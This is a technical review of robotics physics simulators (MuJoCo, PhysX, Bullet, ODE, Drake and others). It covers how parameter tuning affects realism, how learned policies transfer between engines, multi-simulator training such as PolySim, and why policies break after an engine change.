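Tuning changed which engine did best on five of the ten tasks, with the largest reversal on the two cylinder tasks. With default settings, PyBullet's error was 491 m for the plastic cylinder and 503 m for the wooden one, probably because the cylinder rolled off the edge of the simulated floor and kept falling. An object in free fall covers 490 m in ten seconds, and the simulated arm never moved faster than 0.7 m/s, so it can't have rolled a cylinder that far. After tuning, PyBullet was the best engine on both cylinder tasks.

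Rolling friction stops a real cylinder, but it is zero by default in PyBullet and was not among the 31 shared parameters. The tuned engine still put the cylinder in the right place, which suggests that the algorithm used other parameters to compensate.

Collins and colleagues also looked for one set of parameters to serve all ten tasks, scored by the sum of the ten errors. ODE did best, but tuning only lowered its sum from 2.30 m to 1.74 m, while the lowest errors from tuning each task separately add up to 0.62 m. Part of the gap arises because those lowest errors come from different engines and because the combined search was harder. Still, if tuning had found the true friction and masses, the same values should have worked for every task that used the same arm and materials. The team scored each fit on the recording used for fitting, so the small errors in the table are weak evidence of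 how well a tuned engine would predict a new motion.

Adding 26 more parameters, including rolling friction, made the best result worse on four of the ten tasks. Extra parameters can't make the best possible fit worse, so the search failed to find it on those tasks. Some runs hit a limit of 168 hours.

Timestep, object friction and maximum joint speed affected realism most. The timestep has no true real-world value, but the best values were mostly near each simulator's default, so the team recommends starting there.

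### Thrown cubes and a jumping robot

Brian Acosta, William Yang and Michael Posa studied faster collisions in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*. They used 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table and fitted friction, stiffness and damping in MuJoCo, Bullet and Drake, a robotics simulator with a spring-like contact model. The results table gives the average error along the cube's path.

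| Engine | Fitted friction | Fitted stiffness | Fitted damping | Position error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 10,800 N/m | 0.4 s/m | 1.4 cm | 16.5° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 1,800 N/m | 27 N·s/m | 1.5 cm | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 3,300 N/(kg·m) | 45 N·s/(kg·m) | 2.5 cm | 21.7° |

The friction coefficients are directly comparable, but the stiffness and damping values are not because they follow different contact laws. The testers measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the table surface until the cube started to slide. To match the tosses, Bullet needed twice that value and Drake about half. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine needs its own value to make up for effects that its contact model leaves out.

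The testers simulated the tosses at 1,480 updates per second, and shorter timesteps did not improve any engine's predictions. The remaining errors therefore come mostly from the models and their inputs. MuJoCo's soft contacts lasted longer, with lower peak forces, and removed energy more slowly. The testers could correct this for individual tosses, but no setting improved the average over all tosses.

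The cube hardly bounces. Its coefficient of restitution, the ratio of rebound speed to impact speed, is 0.125, so it would rebound about 3 mm if dropped flat from 20 cm. Drake and Bullet reproduced this landing well, but their simulated cubes bounced even less than the real one. The cube bounced more in MuJoCo, but it also sank deeper into the table.

Usually the missing bounce added only a little to the position error, but occasionally the real cube bounced onto another face while the simulated one slid to a stop. To roll over an edge, the cube has to lift its centre by 2.1 cm. If it has barely enough energy to do that, a tiny error can leave the simulated cube a quarter turn away from the real one. This helps explain why the rotation errors have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, which is larger than the average error for Drake and Bullet. All three engines did badly on some tosses,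 often ones where an edge or corner struck the table while sliding, but the testers found no property that reliably identified these tosses in advance. An engine can thus predict the typical landing position to within a couple of centimetres, but it can't reliably predict which face will end up on top when the cube only just rolls over or only just fails to.

The ranking reversed for Cassie, a two-legged robot. The testers replayed the measured motor torques from 22 jumps and scored a 50 ms window around each landing. On a weighted scale, MuJoCo's error was 30.0 and Drake's was 38.0. MuJoCo's soft contacts may suit Cassie's rubber foot pads better than acrylic on wood. But the two robot models also differed in that MuJoCo simulated the rods that link the joints of Cassie's legs, while Drake replaced them with springs and lumped masses. Height errors in the recordings, which the team corrected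 by up to 2 cm, accounted for about a fifth of each score.

Bullet could not be included because it had no built-in way to represent the motors' armature, which matters a lot for Cassie. The team also considered the PhysX-based Isaac Gym but left it out because it did not yet let users change the softness of its contacts and predicted the data poorly without that option.

A wide range of stiffness and damping values gave similar errors in every engine, so Acosta and colleagues think users don't need to fit contact parameters extensively. The friction value did affect the errors for the cube, which slid a lot. Cassie's feet did not slip, so its jumps can't be used to determine the right friction value.

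### Current versions of MuJoCo and PhysX

In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested recent versions of PhysX and MuJoCo. They recorded a two-armed robot handling five objects, then replayed its joint and gripper commands in MuJoCo 3.10, MuJoCo Warp and PhysX (through Isaac Sim 6.0). They first fitted each object's contact settings, and sometimes its shape, in MuJoCo, then copied the result into the other two engines. Errors are in millimetres for the kettle, gum box and sponge, and in camera-image pixels for the shuttlecock and pen.

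| Object | MuJoCo, before and after fitting | MuJoCo Warp, copied fit | PhysX, copied fit | PhysX, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 39.6 → 25.2 mm | 25.1 mm | 26.2 mm | – |
| Gum box | 12.8 → 12.2 mm | 13.6 mm | 11.5 mm | – |
| Sponge | 35.0 → 20.8 mm | 21.8 mm | 524.6 mm | 26.7 mm |
| Shuttlecock | 19.7 → 11.2 px | 11.3 px | 97.4 px | 21.1 px |
| Pen | 9.3 → 9.5 px | 9.5 px | 251.1 px | 9.3 px |

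MuJoCo's fitted settings worked in PhysX for the kettle and the gum box but failed for the other three objects. With the copied settings, the robot could no longer lift the sponge, which it had previously lifted in PhysX with an error of only 25.5 mm. Yang and colleagues suspect that the copied settings lacked an equivalent of MuJoCo's soft-contact settings.

The shuttlecock and pen rolled away in PhysX before the gripper closed. They also did so in MuJoCo when the team switched off its resistance to rolling and twisting, so the PhysX model probably failed because it lacked this resistance. The team fixed the problem by damping the objects' rotation. The pen's damping rate was 500 per second, which would remove most of its spin within 5 ms. Rolling friction on a real pen is much weaker, so the fix reproduces the task using unrealistic physics.

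For the sponge, the finger contacts in PhysX were given their own spring and damper, and friction was refitted. The reported 36% improvement, from 41.5 to 26.7 mm, is between two runs that both used the new contact settings. PhysX had been slightly more accurate before any of these changes.

These results rest on one recording per object. The team looked at the later part of each recording during development, so that part is not an independent check. The data also can't determine every parameter. For example, raising the kettle's mass from 0.4 to 1.6 kg changed the error by less than 0.3 mm. The shuttlecock comparison gives MuJoCo an advantage, because the team never fitted the shuttlecock's friction separately in PhysX.

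### How much of the difference survives fitting?

Fitting leaves some differences between engines, but they are often smaller than the gains from fitting. On the thrown cube, MuJoCo's position error was still about 1.7 times Bullet's after fitting. On the kettle and gum box, the errors of fitted MuJoCo and PhysX differed by about 1 mm, while fitting had reduced MuJoCo's error on the kettle by 14 mm. In the fitted 2020 results, the best engine varies by task, but the tables list only that engine's error, so they don't show how close the others came.

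If an engine or model leaves out an effect such as armature or rolling friction, fitting its other parameters can compensate only on particular motions. Improving the contact settings also leaves some error. In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026), fitting reduced MuJoCo's average error on test trajectories by 36%, from 1.14 to 0.73 on the paper's own scale.

Allen, Rubanova and colleagues (*Learning rigid dynamics with face interaction graph networks*, 2022) trained a neural network on recordings of a robot pushing objects, and it predicted such pushes more accurately than MuJoCo and Bullet. They worked at DeepMind, which owns MuJoCo, but they also had a new method to promote. If a network can predict the motion better, at least part of the engines' remaining error comes from their contact models or settings rather than from random variation in the pushes.

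The evidence isn't enough to rank all five engines. The cube tosses compare MuJoCo with Bullet, the 2020 tuning compares Bullet with ODE, and the 2026 replays compare MuJoCo with PhysX. None of them includes Havok. These tests use different objects and error measures, so their results can't be combined. ODE's results come from versions at least six years old, and PhysX's from five recordings.

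## How well do policies trained in one engine perform in another?

Policies usually perform much worse in an engine they weren't trained in. In the most detailed recent test, policies for a simulated humanoid succeeded in 99% of runs in the simulator they were trained in and in 30% of runs in other simulators. Some policies fail immediately in a new engine, while others perform almost as well as before. Many policies work in a second engine even though policies trained in that engine fail in the first.

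### A hand-designed walker in four engines

Some controllers move easily between engines. In *LocoTest* (2011), Giovanni and Yin took a controller that made a two-legged character walk in ODE and also ran it in PhysX, Bullet and Vortex. People wrote the controller's rules, so it involved no learning. At every timestep, simulated springs and dampers pull the joints towards target angles, and the character keeps its balance by adjusting where it puts its feet.

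Erez and colleagues describe Giovanni and Yin's study as a comparison of ODE, Bullet, Havok and Vortex that used a controller called SIMBICON. However, Giovanni and Yin used a newer controller by Coros and colleagues. They also tested PhysX but not Havok, which they left out for lack of space, so their results provide no evidence about Havok.

A first-year graduate student with no experience in simulation or control moved the controller to the other engines within four weeks, and the character walked in all of them straight away. Giovanni and Yin then compared nine styles of walking by measuring the average distance of the character's limbs from their positions in ODE, as a percentage of the character's height. This distance was at most 3% in Vortex, 1% to 6% in Bullet and, for eight of the nine styles, 2% to 15% in PhysX. They report 83% in PhysX for the ninth, a cartoonish sneak, but this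 may be a misprint because they also say the walks looked quite similar in all the engines.

They also lengthened the timestep until something went wrong.

| Engine | Largest timestep before the simulation became unstable | Largest timestep before the character fell |
|---|---|---|
| ODE, large-matrix solver | 18 ms | 1.6 ms |
| ODE, QuickStep | 18 ms | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX | 150 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Bullet | 100 ms | 1.3 ms |
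| Vortex | 35 ms | 1.6 ms |

PhysX remained stable at timesteps eight times longer than ODE did, but its character was the first to fall as timesteps increased. An engine's stability is thus a poor guide to whether a controller will work in it. The timesteps at which characters fell also varied much less between engines than the timesteps at which the engines became unstable. This is probably because the controller computes its springs and dampers explicitly, which Giovanni and Yin note requires small timesteps.

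In another test, the walking character received a push of about 290 N for a fifth of a second. Its feet strayed from their usual paths by 16% to 20% of its height, depending on the engine. Four walking cycles later, the deviation was below 4% in every engine.

Giovanni and Yin conclude that the choice of engine is not crucial if the controller is general and robust enough. They limit this conclusion to the type of controller they tested, and they ran every engine with default settings. A controller that can recover from a hard push can also handle the small differences between two engines' contact forces. A policy trained in a single engine may not have this ability.

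### Pendulums, a cheetah and an ant

*Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) tested learned policies on five standard tasks. In cart-pole and the inverted pendulum, the policy moves a cart to balance a pole. The double pendulum has a second pole on top of the first. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and Ant is a four-legged walker.

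They used existing versions of each task. Cart-pole had versions in Bullet, ODE and OpenAI Gym, a collection of learning tasks whose cart-pole uses hand-written equations instead of an engine. The other four tasks had versions in MuJoCo and Bullet. For each combination of task, version and learning algorithm, they trained 100 policies that differed only in random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. They then ran every policy 100 times in each version of its task.

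The table gives average scores for the tasks that have a MuJoCo version. TD3, SAC, DDPG, PPO and TRPO are learning algorithms. An arrow means a policy was moved to the other engine without further training.

| Task and algorithm | Trained and tested in Bullet | Bullet → MuJoCo | Trained and tested in MuJoCo | MuJoCo → Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, TD3 | 182 | 2.4 | 199 | 112 |
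| Inverted pendulum, SAC | 153 | 2.4 | 199 | 130 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 175 | 6 | 17 | 105 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,855 | 95 | 1,709 | 1,141 |
| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1,488 | 112 | 1,762 | 401 |
| HalfCheetah, TRPO | −452 | −1,985 | −1,490 | −1,153 (printed as 1,153) |
| Ant, TD3 | 2,012 | −1,407 | 600 | 345 |
| Ant, SAC | 956 | −155 | 138 | 448 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine for training policies that transfer to other engines, and that no algorithm generalises when trained in Bullet. Results on the inverted pendulum, where the maximum score is 200, seem to support this. TD3 policies trained in Bullet scored 182 in Bullet but only 2.4 in MuJoCo, while those trained in MuJoCo scored 112 in Bullet.

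MuJoCo's policies were tested in only one other engine, Bullet. Cart-pole was the only task with three versions (ODE, Gym and Bullet), and none of them used MuJoCo. On cart-pole, PPO policies scored 193 to 195 in the version they had trained in. Policies moved from ODE to Gym scored 118, and those moved from Gym to ODE scored 76. Every move into or out of Bullet gave a score between 13 and 26. The task involves no contact, so differences in contact solvers can't explain these failures. The cause is more likely how each version sets up the task.

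On the inverted pendulum, DDPG policies trained in MuJoCo averaged only 17 there, so they had hardly learned to balance the pole, yet they averaged 105 in Bullet. TD3 policies, which had mastered the task in MuJoCo, averaged only slightly more in Bullet, at 112. Each average covers 100 policies, and the two Bullet averages are uncertain by about 4 and 3 points, so the 7-point gap is little more than noise. The most likely explanation is that Bullet's pendulum is easier to balance. If so, the difference between the two directions of transfer reflects the difficulty of the two versions more than the quality of what policies learn in MuJoCo.

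The HalfCheetah results can't support any conclusion about transfer, because the policies barely learned the task. The usual reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a cheetah that never moved would score about zero. The TRPO policies scored −1,490 in MuJoCo, where they were trained. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro say that these policies generalise well because they scored about the same in Bullet, but policies that can't run had little performance to lose when moved to another engine. The paper gives their Bullet score as 1,153, but its text puts most of the scores between −500 and −3,000, so a minus sign is probably missing.

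The Bullet and MuJoCo versions of Ant don't give the policy the same information. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro report that most of the variables in Bullet's version are dummies, and therefore expected transfer to MuJoCo to fail. If an input to the neural network is always zero during training, training never adjusts the connections from that input, so they keep their random starting values. When the input is nonzero in another engine, those connections disturb the policy's actions at random. This would happen even if both versions ran on the same engine.

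A policy's score in its training engine is a poor baseline for judging transfer. Ants trained with TD3 in MuJoCo kept 58% of their score when moved to Bullet, which Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro count as good generalisation, but they reached only 17% of the score of ants trained in Bullet from the start. The two engines' versions of the ant task may also reward the same behaviour differently, since ants trained with SAC in MuJoCo scored three times as much in Bullet as in MuJoCo.

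Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro did not tune the learning algorithms for any task because they wanted to compare transfer, not the algorithms. This makes it hard to tell a failure to transfer from a failure to learn. The best evidence for MuJoCo as a training engine is the double pendulum with PPO, where policies learned well in both MuJoCo and Bullet. Policies trained in MuJoCo scored 1,141 in Bullet, which is 61% of what policies trained in Bullet scored there. Policies trained in Bullet scored 95 in MuJoCo.

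The study's main strength is its use of 100 seeds. TD3 policies trained in MuJoCo nearly all scored 200 there, but in Bullet their scores ranged from about 75 to 200. Someone who trained only one policy could have concluded that transfer was perfect or that it was poor, depending on the seed.

### A humanoid in four simulators

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied a much harder task, in which policies had to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot imitate 14 recorded movements of varying difficulty. A run counted as a failure if the robot's body parts were, at any moment, more than half a metre out of position on average.

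They trained policies in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, and tested them in those three simulators and in MuJoCo. They matched friction, contact settings, motors, masses, gravity and timesteps as closely as the simulators allowed. For this comparison they did not use domain randomization, the common practice of varying such parameters during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of values. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

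| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100 | 32 | 23 | 50 |
| Isaac Sim | 14 | 96 | 60 | 4 |
| Genesis | 4 | 72 | 100 | 12 |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on PhysX, but policies transferred poorly between them, with success rates of 32% in one direction and 14% in the other. Policies trained in Isaac Gym did better in MuJoCo than in Isaac Sim, and those trained in Isaac Sim did far better in Genesis, which has its own engine, than in Isaac Gym. Sharing an engine therefore predicts little about transfer, and running a policy in a second PhysX simulator is a meaningful test.

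Success again depended on which simulator was used for training and which for testing. Policies trained in Genesis succeeded in 72% of runs in Isaac Sim, and Isaac Sim policies succeeded in 60% of runs in Genesis, which is fairly balanced. But Isaac Gym policies succeeded about five times as often in Genesis as Genesis policies did in Isaac Gym. Lei and colleagues trained no policies in MuJoCo alone, so their results can't confirm or refute the 2020 claim that MuJoCo is the best engine to train in.

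Success rates are a better guide in this study than tracking errors. In MuJoCo, Isaac Sim's policies failed in 96% of runs, against 50% for Isaac Gym's, yet they had a lower average position error (175 mm against 214 mm). A policy that fails early probably has less time to drift from the recorded movement, which would keep its average error low.

Object handling can also fail after a change of engine, as the replays by Yang and colleagues showed. A replay can't react to the change, though. A policy that observes a pen rolling away could try again, but only if its training included something similar.

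### Training in several engines at once

If a policy fails because it has adapted to one engine, an obvious remedy is to train it in several. Lei and colleagues argue that domain randomization can't replace this, because it changes parameters such as friction but not the contact solver or integrator.

The idea is at least 16 years older than their paper. Boeing (2009) wrote software, described in *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer*, that lets one robot model run in many engines, so that a search for good controllers could score each candidate in all of them. He reasoned that independent engines are probably right where they agree, and that a controller should not depend on any one engine's result where they disagree. For example, engines may differ slightly on when a foot touches the ground, so a controller that has to walk in all of them can't rely on an exact landing time.

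Boeing tested this on Andy2, a two-legged robot 35 cm tall. He used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of controllers, scores them, and combines and alters the best to make new ones. Controllers consistently scored higher in PhysX than in ODE, so adding up the raw scores would have favoured controllers that suited PhysX. Boeing therefore rescaled the scores within each engine before adding them. A controller that fell over in any engine scored zero.

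One researcher evolved eight walking controllers in single engines and eight in several engines together, then ran all 16 on a real robot. Of the single-engine controllers, one that was evolved in ODE walked, another occasionally managed half a step, and the other six failed. All eight multi-engine controllers walked, and six of them did about as well as a controller designed by hand. If both methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

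In one case Boeing also ran a single-engine controller in a second engine. The robot walked steadily in the first engine, but in the second it rocked from side to side on the spot and fell after about five seconds. The real robot took one step and fell. Testing in the second engine would have predicted the failure on the real robot, although not its details.

Evaluating each candidate in two engines took 1.8 times as long as in one, rather than twice as long, because the program stopped evaluating a candidate as soon as it failed in one engine. Boeing had evolved four controllers for an earlier robot, Andy, in a single, more accurate simulator. That took more than five times as much computing, and only two of the four worked on the robot. The better one averaged 4.1 steps before falling.

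The method depends on the engines making different mistakes. Boeing assumed that each engine agrees with reality more often than not, but acknowledged that several engines may share a collision method and therefore the same bias. For example, PhysX and Havok both lacked the gyroscopic term in 2015, so a controller trained in both would have been exposed to the same error.

Boeing and Bräunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, presented the use of multiple simulators as a way to get robust controllers without using a physical robot while searching for them. *Bridging the Reality Gap* later used two simulators to evolve a kick for Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each simulator was meant to expose kicks that relied on a weakness in the other. The evolved kick transferred to the real robot with "reasonable fidelity".

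PolySim applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, although Lei and colleagues do not cite Boeing. Each simulator runs as a separate program, and software called a router translates between them so that the policy receives observations and rewards in the same format from all of them. In every training iteration, the policy learns from movements simulated in each engine.

A policy trained in a combination of simulators can be compared with the single-simulator policies by testing it in a simulator that was not used in its training.

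| Tested in | Trained in | Success | Best of these simulators alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40% | 14% (Isaac Sim) |
| Isaac Sim | Isaac Gym and Genesis | 83% | 72% (Genesis) |
| MuJoCo | Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis | 56% | 50% (Isaac Gym) |
| MuJoCo | Isaac Sim and Genesis | 10% | 12% (Genesis) |

Combining simulators helped in three of these four cases, by between 6 and 26 percentage points. In the fourth, it did no better than Genesis alone. The choice of simulators also matters a lot. In the last two rows, success in MuJoCo was 10% without Isaac Gym in the mix and 56% with it, but Isaac Gym alone reached 50%.

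Lei and colleagues say in their abstract that training in three simulators "improves execution success by 52.8%" in MuJoCo over an Isaac Sim baseline. The gain is in percentage points, from 3.6% to 56.4%, and the Isaac Sim policy was the weakest of the three trained in a single simulator. The gain over the strongest, trained in Isaac Gym, is 6.4 points. The larger figure is still relevant because someone who had to choose one simulator in advance might have chosen the weakest, but it reflects the harm from a bad choice more than the benefit of mixing simulators.

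The gain of 6.4 points is also uncertain. All the success rates in the study are multiples of 1/140, which suggests that each of the 14 movements was tested ten times. The gain would then be nine runs, and a single movement that went from one success in ten to ten in ten would account for all of it. Lei and colleagues report such a change for a movement called Kobe. In MuJoCo, policies trained in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim with domain randomization succeeded in 10% of runs, as did one trained in both simulators, while the policy trained in all three succeeded every time. The study doesn't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, and the 2020 study found that transfer can depend heavily on the random seed.

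Mixing simulators helped less in the simulators used for training. Adding Genesis to Isaac Gym left success in Isaac Gym at 100% and cut the average position error from 140 to 109 mm, but joint positions relative to the robot's pelvis became slightly less accurate. Training in all three simulators lowered success in Isaac Gym to 93%.

Lei and colleagues also trained policies in one simulator after another, on five of the movements. This raised success by only 3.5% in Isaac Sim and 4.9% in Genesis, neither of which was used in training, and lowered it in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Training in a third simulator sometimes made a policy worse in the earlier ones. Lei and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites a skill the neural network learned earlier. Training in parallel avoids this because every update includes data from all the simulators.

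They describe the extra time needed to mix simulators as small, since an iteration took 5.0 seconds with all three and 4.7 with Genesis alone. But Genesis was the slowest of the three, and Isaac Gym alone took 2.1 seconds. For the hardest movements, which took 20,000 iterations, mixing therefore means about 28 hours of training instead of 12. Much of that extra time went toward a small improvement in MuJoCo over policies trained only in Isaac Gym.

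Lei and colleagues also ran policies trained in several combinations of simulators on a real G1, without further training, and report that all of them worked. Training also used domain randomization, and they give no success rates or comparison with single-simulator policies on the robot. Boeing's experiment was far simpler but is better evidence that mixing engines helps on real hardware, because it included that comparison.

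### The theorem behind PolySim

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators is closer to reality than any one of them. They define the gap of a simulator P as the largest difference, over a set of policies, between a policy's score in P and its score in reality. They then show that

gap(P) ≤ C · D(P), with C = γL/(1 − γ).

D(P) is P's largest one-step error over all states and actions. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count, and L is a limit on how quickly a policy's expected score can change between nearby states. With γ = 0.99, C is 99 times L, so small errors in each step can add up to a large difference in the score.

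The mixture is a simulator that picks one engine at random at each step, with fixed odds, and uses its result. Lei and colleagues assume that for some choice of odds the mixture has a smaller D than any single engine, and conclude from this that it has a smaller gap.

If one engine is exact, its D is zero and no mixture can do better, so the assumption fails. No engine is exact, but the assumption can fail in less extreme cases too. The distance that they use to measure errors, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move one set of outcomes to turn it into another. Suppose that a box really slides 10 cm after a certain push, and that it slides 9 cm in engine A and 12 cm in engine B. The errors are 1 cm and 2 cm. A mixture that picks A two-thirds of the time gives the right distance on average. But every single outcome is either 9 or 12 cm, so the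 error is

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 2 ≈ 1.33 cm,

which is worse than A alone. Opposite errors don't cancel, because the mixture alternates between the engines and never produces the value in between. When the real outcome is certain, a mixture can't beat the better engine in any one situation.

A mixture of engines can still have a smaller worst error across different situations than any single engine. Suppose A is wrong by 2 cm on pushes and exact on landings, and B is exact on pushes and wrong by 2 cm on landings. Each engine has a worst error of 2 cm, but an even mixture is wrong by 1 cm in both situations. So if reality is close to deterministic, the theorem needs engines that make their worst errors in different situations. This is similar to Boeing's condition, and nobody can verify it without measurements of the real robot. Choosing the odds would require the same measurements, since the proof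 uses the best possible mixture and a poor one can be worse than a single engine.

The final step of the proof is also weak, because lowering the upper limit on the gap doesn't necessarily make the gap smaller. Lei and colleagues assert that some policy comes close to the limit, yet they state the theorem for any set of policies. If the set contains only one policy, and its score in engine A happens to equal its real score, then A's gap is zero and a mixture will generally do worse. Their abstract claims only that mixing gives a tighter upper limit, which their argument supports under its assumption.

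The theorem also doesn't quite describe what PolySim does. The mixture in the theorem can switch engines at every step, whereas PolySim simulates each robot in a single engine. If a policy can tell from the robot's movements which engine it is in, it could learn a separate way of moving for each engine, and these might not work in a new one.

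## Why does changing the engine break a policy?

The transfer results don't show why policies fail in a new engine, because a change of engine usually changes several things at once. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) lists three differences between MuJoCo and DART, which both use joint coordinates. DART prevents any overlap at the end of a timestep and enforces joint limits exactly, whereas MuJoCo's contacts and joint limits are both soft. MuJoCo also adds armature to the joints. In *Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning* (2017), policies moved from MuJoCo to DART performed badly, and even after further training in DART they did worse than policies trained there from scratch. Any of the three differences could be responsible, or something else in how the two versions of the task were set up.

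There are six main candidates:

- Mismatched models. The two engines hold different descriptions of the robot, its motors or what the policy observes.
- Contact formulation. The engines compute different forces from the same touch.
- Integrator and timestep. The engines advance time by different rules or in different slices.
- Joint damping. One engine computes damping torques in a way that is stable, and the other does not.
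- Selection. Training favours policies that one engine happens to score too highly.
- Compounding. Small differences grow because the policy reacts to their consequences.

The cleanest way to test a cause is to change one thing within a single engine and see whether the policy fails. A failure shows that the change is enough to break a policy, but not that it explains a particular failure after switching engines. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, where a pen rolled away once they removed MuJoCo's resistance to rolling. The result supports a difference in contact as the explanation but doesn't rule out other differences between the models and solvers.

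### Mismatched models

The best evidence about motors comes from a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, in Bullet. In one test, *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* kept the engine the same and changed only the motor model. Each motor's torque was proportional to its current during training, but in the test the relation was nonlinear, based on measurements of the real robot's motors. Although training had varied 25 physical parameters to make the policy robust, the robot still tended to sink to the ground.

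The remedy in the same paper was to train a family of policies that behave differently, then search the family for the one that does best in the new environment. The best policy worked with the realistic motors, so the family already contained a suitable way of walking, and the ordinary policy had settled on a different one.

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained policies in Isaac Gym for TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg, and tested them in MuJoCo. They then changed only the joints, adding a spring of 250 N·m/rad to each one. Of three policies trained with domain randomization, two collapsed and the third made no forward progress. This is a harsh test, because such a spring resists with 50 N·m once a joint has turned 11 degrees. An unmodelled joint property can therefore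 stop a policy, but engines rarely differ by that much.

Smaller errors in a parameter seem less dangerous if training has varied that parameter. When Cha and colleagues widened the parameter ranges by 10% within Isaac Gym, the success rate of the policies trained with randomization fell from 94.1% to 89.5%.

Armature is a harder case, because copying its value from one engine to another can make a policy perform worse. *SKooP* (2026) trained a policy in Isaac Gym that makes Cyberdog 2, a four-legged robot, stand up and move on its hind legs. Isaac Gym sets armature to zero by default, and the paper notes that zero armature causes failure in MuJoCo. This apparently refers to setting it to zero in MuJoCo itself, because the same policy completed every reported MuJoCo test with armature set to 0.002 or 0.005 kg·m².

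Those changes are substantial for a light leg. A shin of 150 g and 20 cm has an inertia of about 0.002 kg·m² at the knee. An armature of 0.005 raises the total to 0.007, so the same torque produces only 29% of the acceleration. The policy still worked despite this mismatch, but its mean squared error in turning speed was 1.8 to 3.2 times as large in MuJoCo as in Isaac Gym across six test conditions. Its error in linear speed was lower in MuJoCo in all six.

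Two of the six conditions, a friction coefficient of 1.0 and an armature of 0.005, seem to be the same test, since both values are the paper's defaults. Their turning errors in Isaac Gym were 0.17 and 0.23, so much of the variation between conditions may be chance. In MuJoCo, both errors were about 0.50, so chance variation of that size can't explain the gap between the engines.

### Contact formulation

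Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, name coordinates, numerical solvers, and friction and contact models as typical reasons why engines give different results. They consider friction and contact decisive when robots handle objects.

A change in contact alone can break a walking or hopping policy. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* trained policies in DART on a one-legged hopper with a rigid foot, then gave it a deformable foot in the same engine. Policies from three common training methods failed, although training had varied friction, bounciness, mass, joint damping and motor strength. The search through a family of policies succeeded again. However, a deformable foot may be a bigger change than a switch between two rigid-body engines.

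*A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* tested such a switch on the Unitree B1, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The leg-control policy came from Isaac Gym and ran unchanged in MuJoCo with impratio set to 1 (the default) and to 100, which makes friction much harder. In each case the robot followed a 23-second series of walking and turning commands with the arm held low, in the middle or high. The table gives the average error in forward speed (m/s) and turning speed (rad/s).

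| Arm position | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo, impratio 1 | MuJoCo, impratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.144 / 0.231 | 0.113 / 0.123 | 0.118 / 0.120 |
| Middle | 0.144 / 0.118 | 0.123 / 0.118 | 0.109 / 0.110 |
| High | 0.163 / 0.114 | 0.123 / 0.122 | 0.112 / 0.118 |

The policy had different problems in each engine. In Isaac Gym, with the arm low, the body kept twisting from side to side, and its turning error was 0.30 rad/s (17 degrees per second) even when the command was to stand still. In MuJoCo the twisting disappeared, but with default friction the feet slid while the robot stood. The average error was no higher in MuJoCo, except for turning with the arm high.

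Average speed error is a poor way to detect sliding. If a robot that already has an error of 0.120 m/s also drifts at an unrelated 1 cm/s, the combined error is only √(0.120² + 0.010²) ≈ 0.1204 m/s. Someone who read only the averages would conclude that the policy had transferred well and miss the sliding feet.

The paper attributes the twisting to PhysX's rigid contact impulses and MuJoCo's smoothness to friction tuning. The friction explanation doesn't fit the table, because the turning error with the arm low had already dropped from 0.231 to 0.123 at MuJoCo's default setting. The contact explanation is plausible but untested, since the team also rebuilt the robot's model for MuJoCo and connected the policy through different control software. Only the two MuJoCo columns differ in a single setting, and their errors differ by at most 0.014 m/s and 0.008 rad/s.

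Neither engine predicted the real robot's behaviour well. In Isaac Gym, the B1 kept twisting with its arm low and had the lowest turning error with its arm high. The real B1 did not keep twisting with its arm low, but its body shook with the arm high.

Cha and colleagues softened MuJoCo's ground by raising the contact's time constant from the default 0.02 seconds to 0.1 seconds. The time constant sets how quickly a virtual spring and damper push a body back out of the floor. The spring's stiffness falls with the square of the time constant, so the ground became about 25 times less stiff. At the commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, the humanoid takes a step every half second. A foot does most of its sinking within about 0.06 seconds of landing on the default ground, but this takes about 0.3 seconds on the softened ground. That is more than half of the step, so the robot pushes off from a surface that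 is still giving way.

All three policies trained with domain randomization fell within six seconds. But Cha and colleagues had also made the ground uneven and changed the shape and mass of the feet, so the falls can't be attributed to softness alone. The policies' performance before these changes is also uncertain, because the reported figures conflict. Cha and colleagues report an average error of 0.20 m/s in unmodified MuJoCo at a command of 0.8 m/s, but elsewhere they give an average speed of 0.42 m/s for the same command, which implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s.

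The study is more useful for explaining why domain randomization may not prepare a policy for a new engine. Cha and colleagues write every difference between two simulations as an extra torque at the joints. In the notation used for MuJoCo's equation of motion, the policy experiences

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ f + τ_gap

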